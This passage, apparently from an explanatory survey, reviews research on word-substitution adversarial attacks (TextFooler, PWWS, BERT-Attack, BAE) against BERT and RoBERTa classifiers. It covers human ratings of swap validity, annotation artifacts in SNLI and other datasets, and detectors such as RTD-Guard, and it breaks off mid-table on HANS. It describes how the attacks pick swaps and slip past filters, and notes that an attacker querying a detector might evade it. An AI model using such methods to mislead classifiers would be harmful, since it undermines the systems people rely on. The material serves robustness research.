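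| Attack | Average without context | Average in context | Valid in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

Workers' ratings of PWWS swaps drop by more than a point once they see the sentence. Its dictionary synonyms are often related to the original word, but in a sense that the sentence doesn't use. BAE has the strictest sentence-similarity threshold of the four attacks but the lowest ratings, which suggests that the threshold is a poor test of whether a swap keeps the meaning.

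Most attacks replace several words, and Hauser and colleagues count an attack as valid only if every swap in it is valid. If each swap is valid with probability v, independently of the others, then an attack with i swaps is valid with probability vⁱ. The overall share of valid attacks is

Σᵢ p(i) vⁱ,

where p(i) is the share of attacks that make i swaps. For TextFooler v is 0.24, so 24% of one-swap attacks are valid, 5.8% of two-swap attacks and 1.4% of three-swap attacks.

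When Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler on their training data, only 11% of the altered news texts and 26% of the altered Yelp reviews differed from the original by one or two words. Even on the generous assumption that all of those had a single swap and all the others had just three, only 3.9% of the attacks on the news texts and 7.3% of those on the reviews would be valid. Hauser and colleagues estimate that about 4% of TextFooler's attacks are valid, with slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. They therefore conclude that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks do not preserve the meaning.

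Hauser and colleagues admit that swaps in the same text are not independent. They argue that assuming independence overestimates the share of valid attacks, partly because a reader who would accept each of three changes alone may reject the three together. But the assumption can also lead to an underestimate, because some texts are easier to alter well than others. If 48% of swaps were valid in half of all texts and none were valid in the other half, the average would still be 24%, but 5.5% of three-swap attacks would be valid instead of 1.4%. In the extreme case, where the swaps in a text are either all valid or all invalid, 24% of attacks would be valid however many words they replaced. The estimate could therefore be several times too low. Even so, it is very unlikely that most of TextFooler's attacks are valid, unless the swaps in short attacks are far better than the rest.

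The definition of a valid attack seems a bigger problem than independence. TextFooler replaces about nine words in an average news text, and one poor choice among them makes the whole text invalid, even if a reader would say that the story is still the same. Fewer attacks are judged invalid when people rate whole texts. In *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) had five annotators rate each pair of original and altered texts from 1 to 4, and kept the pairs that averaged at least 2.5. They attacked RoBERTa with TextFooler and a stricter variant of it, and concluded that up to 70% of the altered texts should be thrown out, which is still high but well below 96%.

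### Why so few of the swaps are synonyms

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, looked for the cause in the sets of candidate replacements. WordNet, the dictionary PWWS uses, gives "recommend" several senses. It lists "commend" as a synonym for the sense of expressing a good opinion, and "urge" and "advocate" for the sense of pushing for something. PWWS pools these lists, so it may well change "I highly recommend it" in a review to "I highly urge it".

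Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 swaps from 4,140 news texts on which PWWS had changed BERT's answer. About 20% of the new words (5,398) were synonyms of the original word in the sense the sentence used. Another 75% were synonyms of the word in some other sense, and about 4% were forms of the original word, such as a different tense. These shares are approximate because a program identified the senses, and such programs make mistakes. Still, the 20% is not far from the 13% of PWWS swaps that Hauser and colleagues' workers accepted.

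The other sources of candidates look worse. For each word that TextFooler had replaced in the news texts, Chiang and Lee compiled lists of 30 candidates. A list from the counter-fitted word vectors contained on average 0.22 synonyms for the sense used in the text, 1.01 synonyms for a different sense, and 1.55 forms of the word itself. A list of BERT's predictions for the masked word contained on average 0.08 synonyms for the sense used in the text, or about one in every twelve lists. Of the 30 candidates, 27 to 29 had no relation to the original word that WordNet records.

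Not all of those words are bad replacements. Chiang and Lee treat being listed as a synonym in WordNet as the minimum requirement, and they did not have people check the words that WordNet doesn't list. For example, "endorse" would work in "I highly recommend it", but WordNet's list for that sense contains only "commend". Workers accepted 24% of the swaps that TextFooler actually made, although right-sense synonyms make up less than 1% of the candidates. The attack's filters may select some of the better words, and readers evidently accept some words that WordNet doesn't list.

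The filters do little to preserve meaning, though. Chiang and Lee replaced words in news texts with different kinds of substitute and measured sentence similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder, as TextFooler does. Antonyms lowered the score about as slowly as synonyms did. Even replacing ten words with random common ones left it at roughly 0.80, and attacks often set their threshold at about 0.85 or lower. Herel and colleagues attribute this weakness to training on context, which also leads masked language models to suggest antonyms.

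Morris (2020) argues in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* that if a swap changes a text's meaning, there is no reason to expect the classifier to keep its answer. The error lies in the similarity model that accepted the text. Morris calls such a text a second-order adversarial example because it gets past the filter, whatever the classifier does. Part of every attack's success rate therefore measures the weakness of a sentence encoder rather than of BERT.

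### People restricted to single-word swaps

If the programs do badly because they draw on poor lists of words, people ought to do better. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, gave 43 crowd workers a set of film reviews and asked them to make a fine-tuned RoBERTa misjudge the sentiment. The workers could replace words but not add or delete any, and were told to keep the meaning and the grammar. After each change they saw the model's new confidence, and colours marked the words that most affected its prediction.

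They succeeded on 48.8% of 170 reviews. In a practice round where they could ignore meaning and grammar, the rate had been 86%. A separate group then rated the sentiment of the altered reviews. Only 58% of the successful human-made ones kept the original sentiment, against 93% of TextFooler's, and TextFooler had succeeded on 99.4% of the reviews. Multiplying the rates, the workers found a sentiment-preserving change for about 28% of the reviews and TextFooler for about 92%. (Both products are rough, because Mozes and colleagues left out texts that the raters placed exactly in the middle of the scale.)

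The workers had far fewer tries than TextFooler, so their results don't prove that good swaps are too scarce for people to find. The workers' successful attacks took about 11 queries to the model on average, compared with 515 for TextFooler's. With so few attempts, softening the criticism or the praise may have been the easiest way to move the model's confidence. The human-made changes shifted the sentiment rating by 1.15 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.28 for TextFooler. Still, in more than a quarter of the reviews, an ordinary crowd worker starting from scratch found a change that fooled the model and left the sentiment alone.

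### How 93% and 4% can both be right

Mozes and colleagues found that 93% of TextFooler's successful attacks kept the sentiment, while Hauser and colleagues estimated that about 4% kept the meaning. The datasets and attacked models differ, but the main reason for the gap is that sentiment is the label, and word swaps can change much of a text's meaning without changing its label.

A swap can reverse the meaning of a sentence without making the whole review seem more positive to readers, as one example in Mozes and colleagues' study shows. The reviewer recommends the film to anyone who has trouble sleeping, calls it one of the "dullest" movies ever, and signs off to finish a nap. TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", which reversed the meaning of that sentence and changed RoBERTa's answer from negative to positive. Yet people who read the whole altered review gave it 1.0 for sentiment,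 the most negative score possible, compared with 1.9 for the original. They presumably read "neatest" as sarcasm because of the surrounding jokes about sleep.

In a larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 people about nine attacks, four of which are discussed above. The texts were reviews of at most 50 words, altered by the attacks in ways that had fooled DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Readers labelled the sentiment of some altered reviews without seeing the originals. They then compared others with their originals and rated whether the meaning survived: no (1), somehow (2), almost (3) or yes (4).

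| Text | Readers gave the correct label | Meaning kept, 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.8% | – |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 |

Readers labelled TextFooler's texts about as accurately as unaltered ones; the difference was not statistically significant. But the texts scored only midway between "somehow" and "almost" on how well they kept the original meaning. Dyrmishi and colleagues also found that replacing more words lowered the meaning score but had no measurable effect on whether readers gave the correct label.

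BAE's 55.4% is close to chance with two possible labels, so when DistilBERT changed its answer on one of BAE's texts, nearly half of the readers would have chosen the new answer too. In Mozes and colleagues' study, 82% of BAE's successful attacks kept the sentiment. The reviews there were much longer, and a reader who meets one badly chosen word in 200 still has plenty of other evidence.

### Which of the two a charge of brittleness needs

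To tell whether a classifier has made an error, one only needs to know the correct label. Some researchers who build attacks check that label. In *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019) had three workers vote on the sentiment of each altered text and counted the text as valid if the vote matched the original's sentiment. A similarity score can't replace this check. Without it, as Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Elephant in the Room*, an attack could "fool" a sentiment classifier just by changing "amazing" to "awful" and leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged.

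By this standard, most of TextFooler's successful attacks on sentiment models cause real errors. For example, any reader can tell that the "neatest" review is negative, but RoBERTa got it wrong.

The usual complaint about BERT is that it changes its answer when someone replaces a word with a synonym. Replacing "dullest" with "neatest" can't support that complaint, because the swap changes the meaning. It shows that the model let one strongly positive word outweigh the rest of the review. That is also a fault, but it is different from failing to recognize synonyms and likely has different causes.

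In natural language inference, the standard of keeping the label is closer to that of keeping the meaning, because the label often depends on a detail. Jin and colleagues' own judges gave altered SNLI sentences the same label as the originals only 85% of the time. Their list of known errors includes "A man with headphones is biking" becoming "A man with headphones is motorcycle". The altered sentence is unclear and could easily have a different relation to the premise.

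Swapped texts can also seem unnatural. Dyrmishi and colleagues' readers thought that 61.5% of TextFooler's texts were computer-altered, compared with 21.4% of the unaltered ones. This may not matter for a spam filter, since a spammer can accept clumsy prose if the link still works. But it matters a lot for claims about how well BERT handles ordinary English, because wrong answers on texts that nobody would write are weak evidence of how it performs on real ones.

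### What remains after strict filtering

Morris and colleagues built a stricter TextFooler to see how many attacks would still succeed. They asked people to rate words and texts at different levels of similarity and set each threshold where the average answer reached "agree". This raised the minimum word similarity to 0.9, from 0.5 in the version they tested. They set the minimum sentence similarity to 0.98, measured with a different encoder, and rejected texts in which LanguageTool found new grammatical errors. Readers' average ratings on the three sentiment datasets rose to between 3.94 and 4.18, but the success rate against BERT fell sharply.

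| Dataset | Original TextFooler | Strict version | Strict version without the word threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% |

The last column shows that the word threshold caused most of the drop in attack success. Removing the grammar checker instead raised success by less than two percentage points on every dataset. A weak search doesn't explain the low rates either. On MR, under the same strict rules, a genetic search succeeded only slightly more often than the greedy search (12.0% versus 10.6%), even though it used about 4,400 queries per review instead of 27.

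These thresholds throw out some good swaps. In one of ten randomly chosen film reviews printed by Morris and colleagues, TextFooler changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film". BERT's prediction changed from negative, with 99.1% confidence, to positive, with 86.6% confidence. The swap looks fair and the error looks serious, but the strict version found no usable swaps for this review. Hauser and colleagues raise the same objection more generally, because their workers accepted many swaps that fall below the thresholds.

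The thresholds also allow some bad swaps. Chiang and Lee found that different forms of one word are closer together in the counter-fitted vectors than true synonyms are, so a high word threshold favours changes of tense or number. The grammar checker is meant to catch the ungrammatical ones but misses most of them. When Chiang and Lee introduced verb errors into 1,039 correct news texts, about 4.4 per text, LanguageTool reported about one error per text. They observe that the strict attack's successes are often ungrammatical changes of tense or number. The swap of "film" for "films" in the review that recommends the Philip Glass soundtrack is a milder example. BERT does make an error there, but the swap changes the word's number rather than replacing it with a synonym.

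Hauser and colleagues tried less drastic thresholds. They also repaired the flaw that lets TextFooler drift, by always comparing with the original text.

| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | Success on AG News | Success on Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 7.5% | 11.1% |

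With the flaw in place, TextFooler succeeded on 85.0% of the news texts and 90.5% of the Yelp reviews at the second-row thresholds. So the drift alone accounts for more than half of its success on the news texts and nearly half on the reviews.

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) also used people to filter altered texts. It collected the output of many attacks, applied automatic rules, then showed each remaining text to five annotators and kept it only if at least four chose the original label. On short film reviews, TextFooler's success rate fell from 95.4% to 9.0% after filtering. The paper summarises the results as showing that around 90% of altered texts change the meaning or mislead people. This overstates what the annotators found, because the automatic rules had already removed 60% to 80% of the texts. Those rules removed texts that failed to fool all three of the models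 under attack or had more than 15% of their words changed, and neither rule tests whether the label is still correct. Of the texts that reached the annotators, about 30% to 40% were removed because the annotators disagreed and another 20% to 30% because they agreed on a different label, so about 30% to 50% remained.

The examples that passed human validation are the best evidence that some of the brittleness is real. On TextFooler's validated examples, a separately trained large BERT averaged only 42.0% accuracy over five tasks. A low score was expected, because the examples were selected for having fooled other copies of BERT and RoBERTa. But DeBERTa, which played no part in the selection, averaged only 65.1%, even though at least four out of five people agreed on the label of each text.

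How brittle BERT is therefore depends on whether a swap must preserve only the text's label or its meaning as well. On short film reviews, TextFooler succeeds 86.6% of the time. If about 86% of its altered texts keep their label, as Dyrmishi and colleagues' readers suggest, then roughly three in four of the reviews that BERT gets right have a label-preserving change that makes it wrong. If the meaning must also survive, Morris and colleagues' success rate of 10.6% is the better guide, though it could be somewhat too low because the thresholds discard some good swaps. At that rate, a BERT classifier that starts at 86% accuracy would still have about 77% under attack, compared with the 11.5% that Jin and colleagues measured.

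## Word statistics of the training data and of successful swaps

When a swap changes BERT's answer but not the correct label, the cause may lie in the labelled training data. The data may contain surface cues, such as a word that occurs mostly in examples with one label. A swap that adds or removes such a word could change BERT's answer.

### How a label gets into the wording

Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in SNLI. Each worker saw an image caption, which served as the premise, and wrote one hypothesis that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely not true. In the instructions' example, the caption was "Two dogs are running through a field". The entailed hypothesis was "There are animals outdoors", the neutral one was "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", and the contradiction was "The pets are sitting on a couch".

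The workers fell into habits, many of which look copied from the example. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, listed the words most typical of each label. "Animal" and "outdoors" are both in the top five for entailment. Neutral hypotheses often add a purpose or a cause, such as "to catch a stick". For contradictions, workers often wrote "nobody" or "no", or described the person in the caption as sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. "Cat" is also a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the captions describe dogs. Length also correlates with the label. About half of the hypotheses with twelve or more tokens are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailed.

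The collection is flawed even if each of these examples has the right label, because it contains too few sleeping people whose captions also describe them as asleep.

### Guessing the answer without the premise

Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses only words and pairs of neighbouring words, on hypotheses without their premises. It chose the right label 67.0% of the time on SNLI and 53.9% on MNLI. Always choosing the most common label would be right 34.3% of the time on SNLI and 35.4% on MNLI. The classifier should have done no better than that, because nobody can tell whether a hypothesis such as "A man is sleeping" follows from a premise without reading the premise.

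Stronger models are only slightly better at predicting labels from the hypothesis alone. A recurrent network reached 69.0% on SNLI in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018), and RoBERTa reached 70% in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022). Most of the clues to the label in the hypotheses therefore seem to be in single words and short phrases. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still uses the method, with a hypothesis-only classifier built on ELECTRA, a later encoder.

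Poliak and colleagues tested a classifier on ten inference datasets, and on six it did better than always guessing the most common label. In one of the six, the hypotheses were made by word substitution. For example, "That is the way the system works" entails "That is the way the framework works", but not "That is the road the system works". The bad replacements often broke the grammar, and the classifier seems to have learned to use this. When Poliak and colleagues checked samples of 50 by hand, 88% of the hypotheses that the classifier had correctly labelled as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it had correctly labelled as not entailed. A model trained on such data may therefore learn to treat a clumsy swap as a change of meaning.

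### A test for single words

Ranking words by how strongly they go with a label has a drawback, which is that a word that occurs only once goes perfectly with whatever label it has. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a test that takes the number of occurrences into account. Let n be the number of examples that contain the word, p the share of them with a given label, and p₀ the share to expect if the word had no connection with the label. Then

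z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation from p₀. Suppose a dataset has three equally common labels, so p₀ is 1/3, and a word occurs in 400 examples, half of which are contradictions. Then z = (0.5 − 0.333) / √(0.222/400) = 0.167/0.0236, or about 7.1.

SNLI contains about 28,000 different words, and some of them will have a high z by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore divide their 1% significance level by 28,000, which puts the threshold at a z of about 5. The word in the example is well above that threshold. If it occurred in only 20 examples, half of them contradictions, its z would be 1.6, which is below the threshold.

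A high z means that an association is hard to attribute to chance, but the association may still be weak. A word that occurs in 40,000 examples, 35% of them contradictions, also has a z of 7.1, although it hardly helps predict the label. In SNLI, "for" and "to" have the highest z for neutral, and "there" has the highest for entailment. The first two presumably come from purpose clauses, and "there" from openings like "There are animals outdoors".

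Gardner and colleagues also show why collecting more data doesn't help. Suppose two labels are equally common and a word has no real connection with either. If writers discard a fraction r of the examples that combine the word with the second label, and write new ones instead, the first label's share of the examples with that word rises from 1/2 to 1/(2 − r). When r is 0.1, the share is 52.6%, however many examples the same writers produce. But z grows with the square root of the number of examples with the word, and passes the threshold of 5 after about 9,000.

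### Whether every such correlation is a fault

Gardner and colleagues argue that in a language-understanding task, all correlations between single words and labels are spurious. In film reviews, for example, a reviewer can write that a film was far from "amazing", or use the word sarcastically, so a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone. A classifier that does so has learned how reviewers tend to use the word rather than how words combine into a meaning. RoBERTa's mistake over the review with "neatest" in place of "dullest" fits this argument well.

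Some words that correlate with a label are real evidence for it, as "amazing" is for a good review. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, gives the example "the pizza was amazing". If reviewers happen to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will correlate with positive sentiment. But changing "pizza" to "movie" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, whereas changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. Only the correlation with "pizza" is spurious in the causal sense, and telling the two correlations apart requires knowledge of the task.

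Eisenstein also shows that language would have to be very odd for single words to carry no information about the label. Suppose that 90% of positive reviews praise the food directly ("was delicious") and the rest deny a fault ("wasn't disappointing"). For words like "delicious" to be equally common with both labels, 90% of negative reviews would have to say "wasn't delicious" and only 10% "was disappointing". A word can therefore correlate with a label without anyone being biased. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) similarly distinguishes words that are irrelevant to the label from words such as "not", which affect the label but don't determine it, and argues that the second kind is more common in language tasks.

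Removing the correlations between single words and labels from the data wouldn't be enough to make a model robust. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give a toy dataset of four examples in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so every z is zero. A model can still memorise the pairs, and it will then label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". Balancing the pairs as well would prevent this, but the model could then learn nothing from the data.

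Eisenstein's distinction seems more useful than the z test for judging word swaps, because it depends on whether changing the word changes the correct answer. A classifier may reasonably treat "amazing" as evidence, but it is wrong to change its answer when a swap leaves the correct answer unchanged. The z test is better suited to finding words that deserve a closer look.

### Cues longer than a word

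Many cues involve phrases or a relation between two sentences, so a list of words misses them. *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2022) describes a program that searches for these cues. The program first learns a grammar from the text of a dataset, without using the labels, and then finds the most probable parse tree for each example. For a sentence pair, a single tree covers both sentences and matches each word in one with a word in the other, or with nothing. The program then ranks every phrase or matched pair of phrases by mutual information, which measures how much the presence or absence of that phrase or pair reveals about the label.

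| Dataset | Pattern | Instances | Training examples | Commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | a low rating in the text | "4 / 10", "3 / 10" | 429 | negative, 96.8% |
| IMDB | a length of time | "30 minutes", "90 minutes" | 1,412 | negative, 76.7% |
| SNLI | subject replaced by an opposite | "man" and "woman" | 1,235 | contradiction, 91.1% |
| SNLI | adjective added | "tall", "sad" | 1,945 | neutral, 72.1% |
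| SNLI | verb repeated | "walking" and "walking" | 1,326 | entailment, 68.4% |
| Quora questions | popular topic in both questions | "new year", "world war" | 2,179 | duplicate, 82.9% |

A word swap can mislead a model by removing a verb that the premise and hypothesis share. If both contain "walking", changing it to "strolling" in the hypothesis removes a sign of entailment, even if "strolling" has no connection with any label. Counting how often "strolling" appears with each label would not reveal this effect.

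Friedman and colleagues also found that, for 17 of 18 patterns, BERT was less accurate on exceptions than on examples that fit the pattern. The exceptions may also be harder for other reasons.

### The words that attacks take out and put in

Hauser and colleagues counted how often the original and replacement words in each swap occur in the data they used to fine-tune BERT. They also checked whether each word is relatively most common in the text's true class. For a business story, they checked whether the word makes up a larger share of business stories than of stories on any of the other three topics.

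| Dataset | Attack | Median occurrences, old → new word | Most common in true class, old → new word |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | TextFooler | 736 → 18 | 67% → 25% |
| AG News | PWWS | 889 → 24 | 60% → 16% |
| AG News | BERT-Attack | 585 → 344 | 66% → 23% |
| AG News | BAE | 617 → 4 | 53% → 9% |
| Yelp | TextFooler | 4,240 → 19 | 73% → 45% |
| Yelp | PWWS | 5,715 → 13 | 75% → 34% |
| Yelp | BERT-Attack | 4,521 → 3,398 | 75% → 36% |
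| Yelp | BAE | 4,601 → 44 | 76% → 42% |

These figures suggest two explanations for the attacks' success. One is that the new words are unfamiliar to the classifier. If a word occurs only 18 times in the fine-tuning data, the classifier has few examples from which to learn what it implies about the topic, and the tokenizer may also split it into pieces. The other is that the classifier associates words with classes, so a swap changes the evidence for each class. Hauser and colleagues remark that it would be no surprise if such swaps fooled a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order; BERT is supposed to do better.

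TextFooler's figures in the last column are close to what chance would produce. On AG News, which has four classes, three in four of its new words are more common in some other class, but so would be about three in four words chosen at random. On Yelp, which has two classes, the figure is 45%, not far from the 50% expected by chance. TextFooler's swaps therefore seem to work more by removing words that point to the right class than by adding words that point to a wrong one.

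BERT-Attack gives better evidence of substitutions that use words associated with the wrong class. Its new words on Yelp are common enough for the counts to be reliable, and only 36% of them are most common in the true class, well below 50%. PWWS and BAE also have low percentages, but some of their new words may not occur in the training data, and such a word can't be most common in any class. Hauser and colleagues suspect that BERT-Attack can find effective common words because its constraints are loose. The other attacks must choose from a narrower set, and may succeed by using words that rarely or never occur in the training data.

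### Why rarity is not enough

If unfamiliarity were the main problem, replacing words at random with rare synonyms should cause many errors. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) has results that help check this. The attacks targeted a fine-tuned RoBERTa that classified 93.4% of IMDB reviews correctly. The typical counts below are averages on a logarithmic scale, converted back to ordinary numbers.

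| How the attack chooses synonyms | Typical occurrences, old → new word | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| random words, random synonyms | 2,000 → 30 | 87.3% |
| random words, most damaging synonyms | 2,000 → 37 | 41.5% |
| PWWS | 990 → 81 | 41.0% |

Random synonyms were the rarest and lowered accuracy the least. The drop in frequency seems to come mostly from the dictionary, since most synonyms of a common word are less common than the word itself. Choosing the most damaging synonym instead of a random one hardly changed how rare the new words were, but cut accuracy by more than half. The search must therefore be selecting for something other than rarity. That could be class association or a change in meaning, since many of the synonyms in the dictionary belong to a different sense of the word.

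When Mozes and colleagues allowed only replacements as common as the original word, the attacks became much weaker. Unfamiliarity could explain this, but so could the smaller number of candidate words, as Mozes and colleagues point out. BERT-Attack is a partial counterexample to the unfamiliarity explanation, because it changed BERT's answer on 93% of the Yelp reviews in Hauser and colleagues' tests, mostly with words that occur thousands of times in the training data. However, few of its swaps keep the meaning. Unfamiliar words may make the other attacks easier, but they are probably not the main reason that the attacks succeed.

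### Spotting a swapped word

Word rarity can help detect an attack even if it doesn't explain the errors. Mozes and colleagues propose a method that replaces each input word that is rare in the training data with its most common synonym or near neighbour, then runs the classifier again. If the probability of the original answer drops by more than a set amount, the method flags the text as altered.

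In one example, PWWS changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", and RoBERTa's prediction changed from positive to negative. The detector restored "smart" and "sweet", and the prediction became positive again. On IMDB, the detector caught 76.4% of PWWS's successful attacks and wrongly flagged 9.3% of unaltered reviews.

*RTD-Guard* looks for words that don't fit their context. It uses ELECTRA, whose pre-training task is to decide, for each token in a text, whether a second model has replaced it. That is very close to the job of finding an attacker's swaps, so the detector needs no further training. It works in four steps:

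1. ELECTRA gives each token a probability of being a replacement.
2. The detector masks the five most suspicious tokens.
3. It queries the classifier twice, once with the original input and once with the masked version.
4. It flags the text if the probability of the original answer changes by more than 0.3.

In one altered news story from the tests, "fraud squad chief" became "hoax battalion leiter". A model trained to find replaced words would probably detect that change.

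In tests on BERT classifiers, RTD-Guard did much better than the frequency method. The figures are AUROC, as a percentage, where 50 is chance.

| Attack on AG News | Frequency method | RTD-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 84.2 | 98.4 |
| PWWS | 91.0 | 98.3 |
| BAE | 71.6 | 97.8 |
| Strict TextFooler | 72.9 | 97.5 |

The frequency method does worst against BAE, even though BAE's new words on AG News were the rarest in Hauser and colleagues' counts. This is probably because BAE's replacements are seldom synonyms of the original words. If an attack changes "powerful" to "short", looking up common synonyms of "short" won't recover "powerful". The method probably works by undoing the swap, so its success isn't evidence that rarity caused the error.

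The last row is more informative about brittleness because an off-the-shelf model can still distinguish most of the strict TextFooler's texts from ordinary ones, even though Morris and colleagues designed it to keep the meaning. Successful swaps evidently tend to look out of place even after strict filtering. However, the tests used texts from standard attacks, and an attacker who could also query the detector might find swaps that get past both models.

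### Whether the classifier uses the cue

*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) argues that a hypothesis-only classifier's accuracy shows that the dataset contains a cue, but not that a separate classifier that reads both sentences relies on it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) repeats the warning and notes that researchers usually test for reliance with new examples in which the cue no longer predicts the label.

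The counts of swapped words have the same weakness. An attack targets the words that matter most to BERT's answer, and in news stories those should be words typical of the topic. The 67% for TextFooler's original words is therefore to be expected whether BERT is a good classifier or merely counts words.

Gururangan and colleagues split SNLI's test set into easy examples, which a classifier that saw only the hypothesis got right, and hard examples, which it got wrong. The best of three pre-BERT inference models scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. They conclude that such models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis. The gap suggests some reliance, but a model that used only those cues would have failed on nearly all of the hard examples.

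Srikanth and Rudinger tested this more directly. They chose SNLI examples whose label a simpler model could guess from cues, kept the hypothesis, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. In one example, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. She walks the ox in a green field in the original premise, and it carries her through the Sahara in the new one. A RoBERTa model trained on ordinary SNLI data gave the new correct label 76% to 90% of the time for five of the six possible label changes, but only 42% of the time for changes from neutral to entailment. So its answers usually matched the premise even when the hypothesis contained a cue to the old label. Elazar and colleagues paired hypotheses with random premises in a larger test and found that reliance on the cues varied with the task and the dataset.

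A poor hypothesis-only score doesn't show that a dataset is free of cues that give away the label either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes an experiment that adds one code word to each premise and one to each hypothesis, chosen so that only the combination reveals the label. A model that sees both sentences can then get every answer right without understanding either. SNLI's repeated verbs are a natural cue of this kind, since a classifier that reads only one of the sentences can't detect the repetition.

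## Controlled test sentences that separate surface cues from meaning

When a surface cue and the meaning of a text point to the same label, a correct answer doesn't show which of them the model used. To find out, researchers build inputs where the two point to different labels and check which one the model follows. For example, every word of "The lawyer visited the doctor" also occurs in the premise "The doctor visited the lawyer", but the premise doesn't entail it. A model that treats shared words as a sign of entailment will get this pair wrong.

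A good test set also includes inputs on which the cue gives the right answer. Otherwise a model could get a perfect score by never choosing entailment.

### An argument task that BERT seemed to have learned

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) fine-tuned BERT to complete arguments. Each example has a claim, a reason for it, and two candidate warrants. A warrant is an unstated assumption that links the reason to the claim. One warrant supports the claim and the other supports its opposite.

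In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that nobody has to use it. The correct warrant is that rival search engines don't redirect users to Google, and the alternative is that they all do.

Choosing correctly seems to require some knowledge of search engines and monopolies. Yet the best of 20 runs of large BERT, which has 24 layers instead of 12, reached 77.0% accuracy, compared with an average of 79.8% for people without training in the task. The median run reached 71.2%.

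BERT gives each warrant a separate score, based on the warrant, the claim and the reason, and the higher score wins. Any word that raises a warrant's score therefore helps it win, whatever the argument is about. Niven and Kao suspected the word "not". Such a cue can only help if it occurs in one warrant and not in the other. If that is the case in α of the n examples, then

coverage = α / n

productivity = (examples among those α in which the warrant with the cue is correct) / α

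With two warrants to choose from, a cue is worth using if its productivity is above 50%. In the training examples, "not" has a coverage of 66% and a productivity of 65%. A model that picked the warrant with "not", and guessed when the cue didn't apply, would be right about 60% of the time (0.66 × 0.65 + 0.34 × 0.5).

In the test examples, however, "not" has a productivity of only 52%, and the same strategy would score about 52%. BERT must have used more than this one word. Niven and Kao found weaker cues in "is", "do" and "are", and strong ones in pairs such as "will not". They also found that BERT depended less on "not" than simpler models did, apparently because it had learned when other cues were better.

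Niven and Kao then trained BERT on the warrants alone, which leaves no argument to complete, and its best run still reached 71.2%. Adding the reason raised the best score by four points, and adding the claim instead raised it by two. They add these gains to the 71% and conclude that cues account for all of BERT's 77%. This sum is rough because it combines the best runs of separately trained models. The median score was lower with the reason added (57.4%) than with the warrants alone (67.5%).

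Their mirrored test set is much better evidence. They copied each example and negated the claim, which makes the other warrant correct. For the claim that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the correct warrant is that all other search engines redirect to it. Every warrant is therefore correct once and incorrect once. A model that looks only at the warrants must choose the same one both times, so it gets exactly half of the answers right, however subtle the cues it uses.

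BERT, trained on the original examples, averaged 50.4% on the mirrored set, and its best run reached 53.3%. Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned "nothing about argument comprehension". That seems right for these fine-tuned copies, but the result doesn't show that pre-training gave BERT no relevant knowledge. The 1,210 training examples may be too few to teach the task, and the cues were easier to learn.

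### Three rules based on shared words

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a natural language inference test set that targets three rules a model could learn from MNLI. A model following any of these rules predicts that a premise entails certain hypotheses made from the premise's words.

| Rule | What the premise supposedly entails | Example where the rule fails | BERT where the rule is right | BERT where the rule is wrong |
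|---|---|---|---|---|
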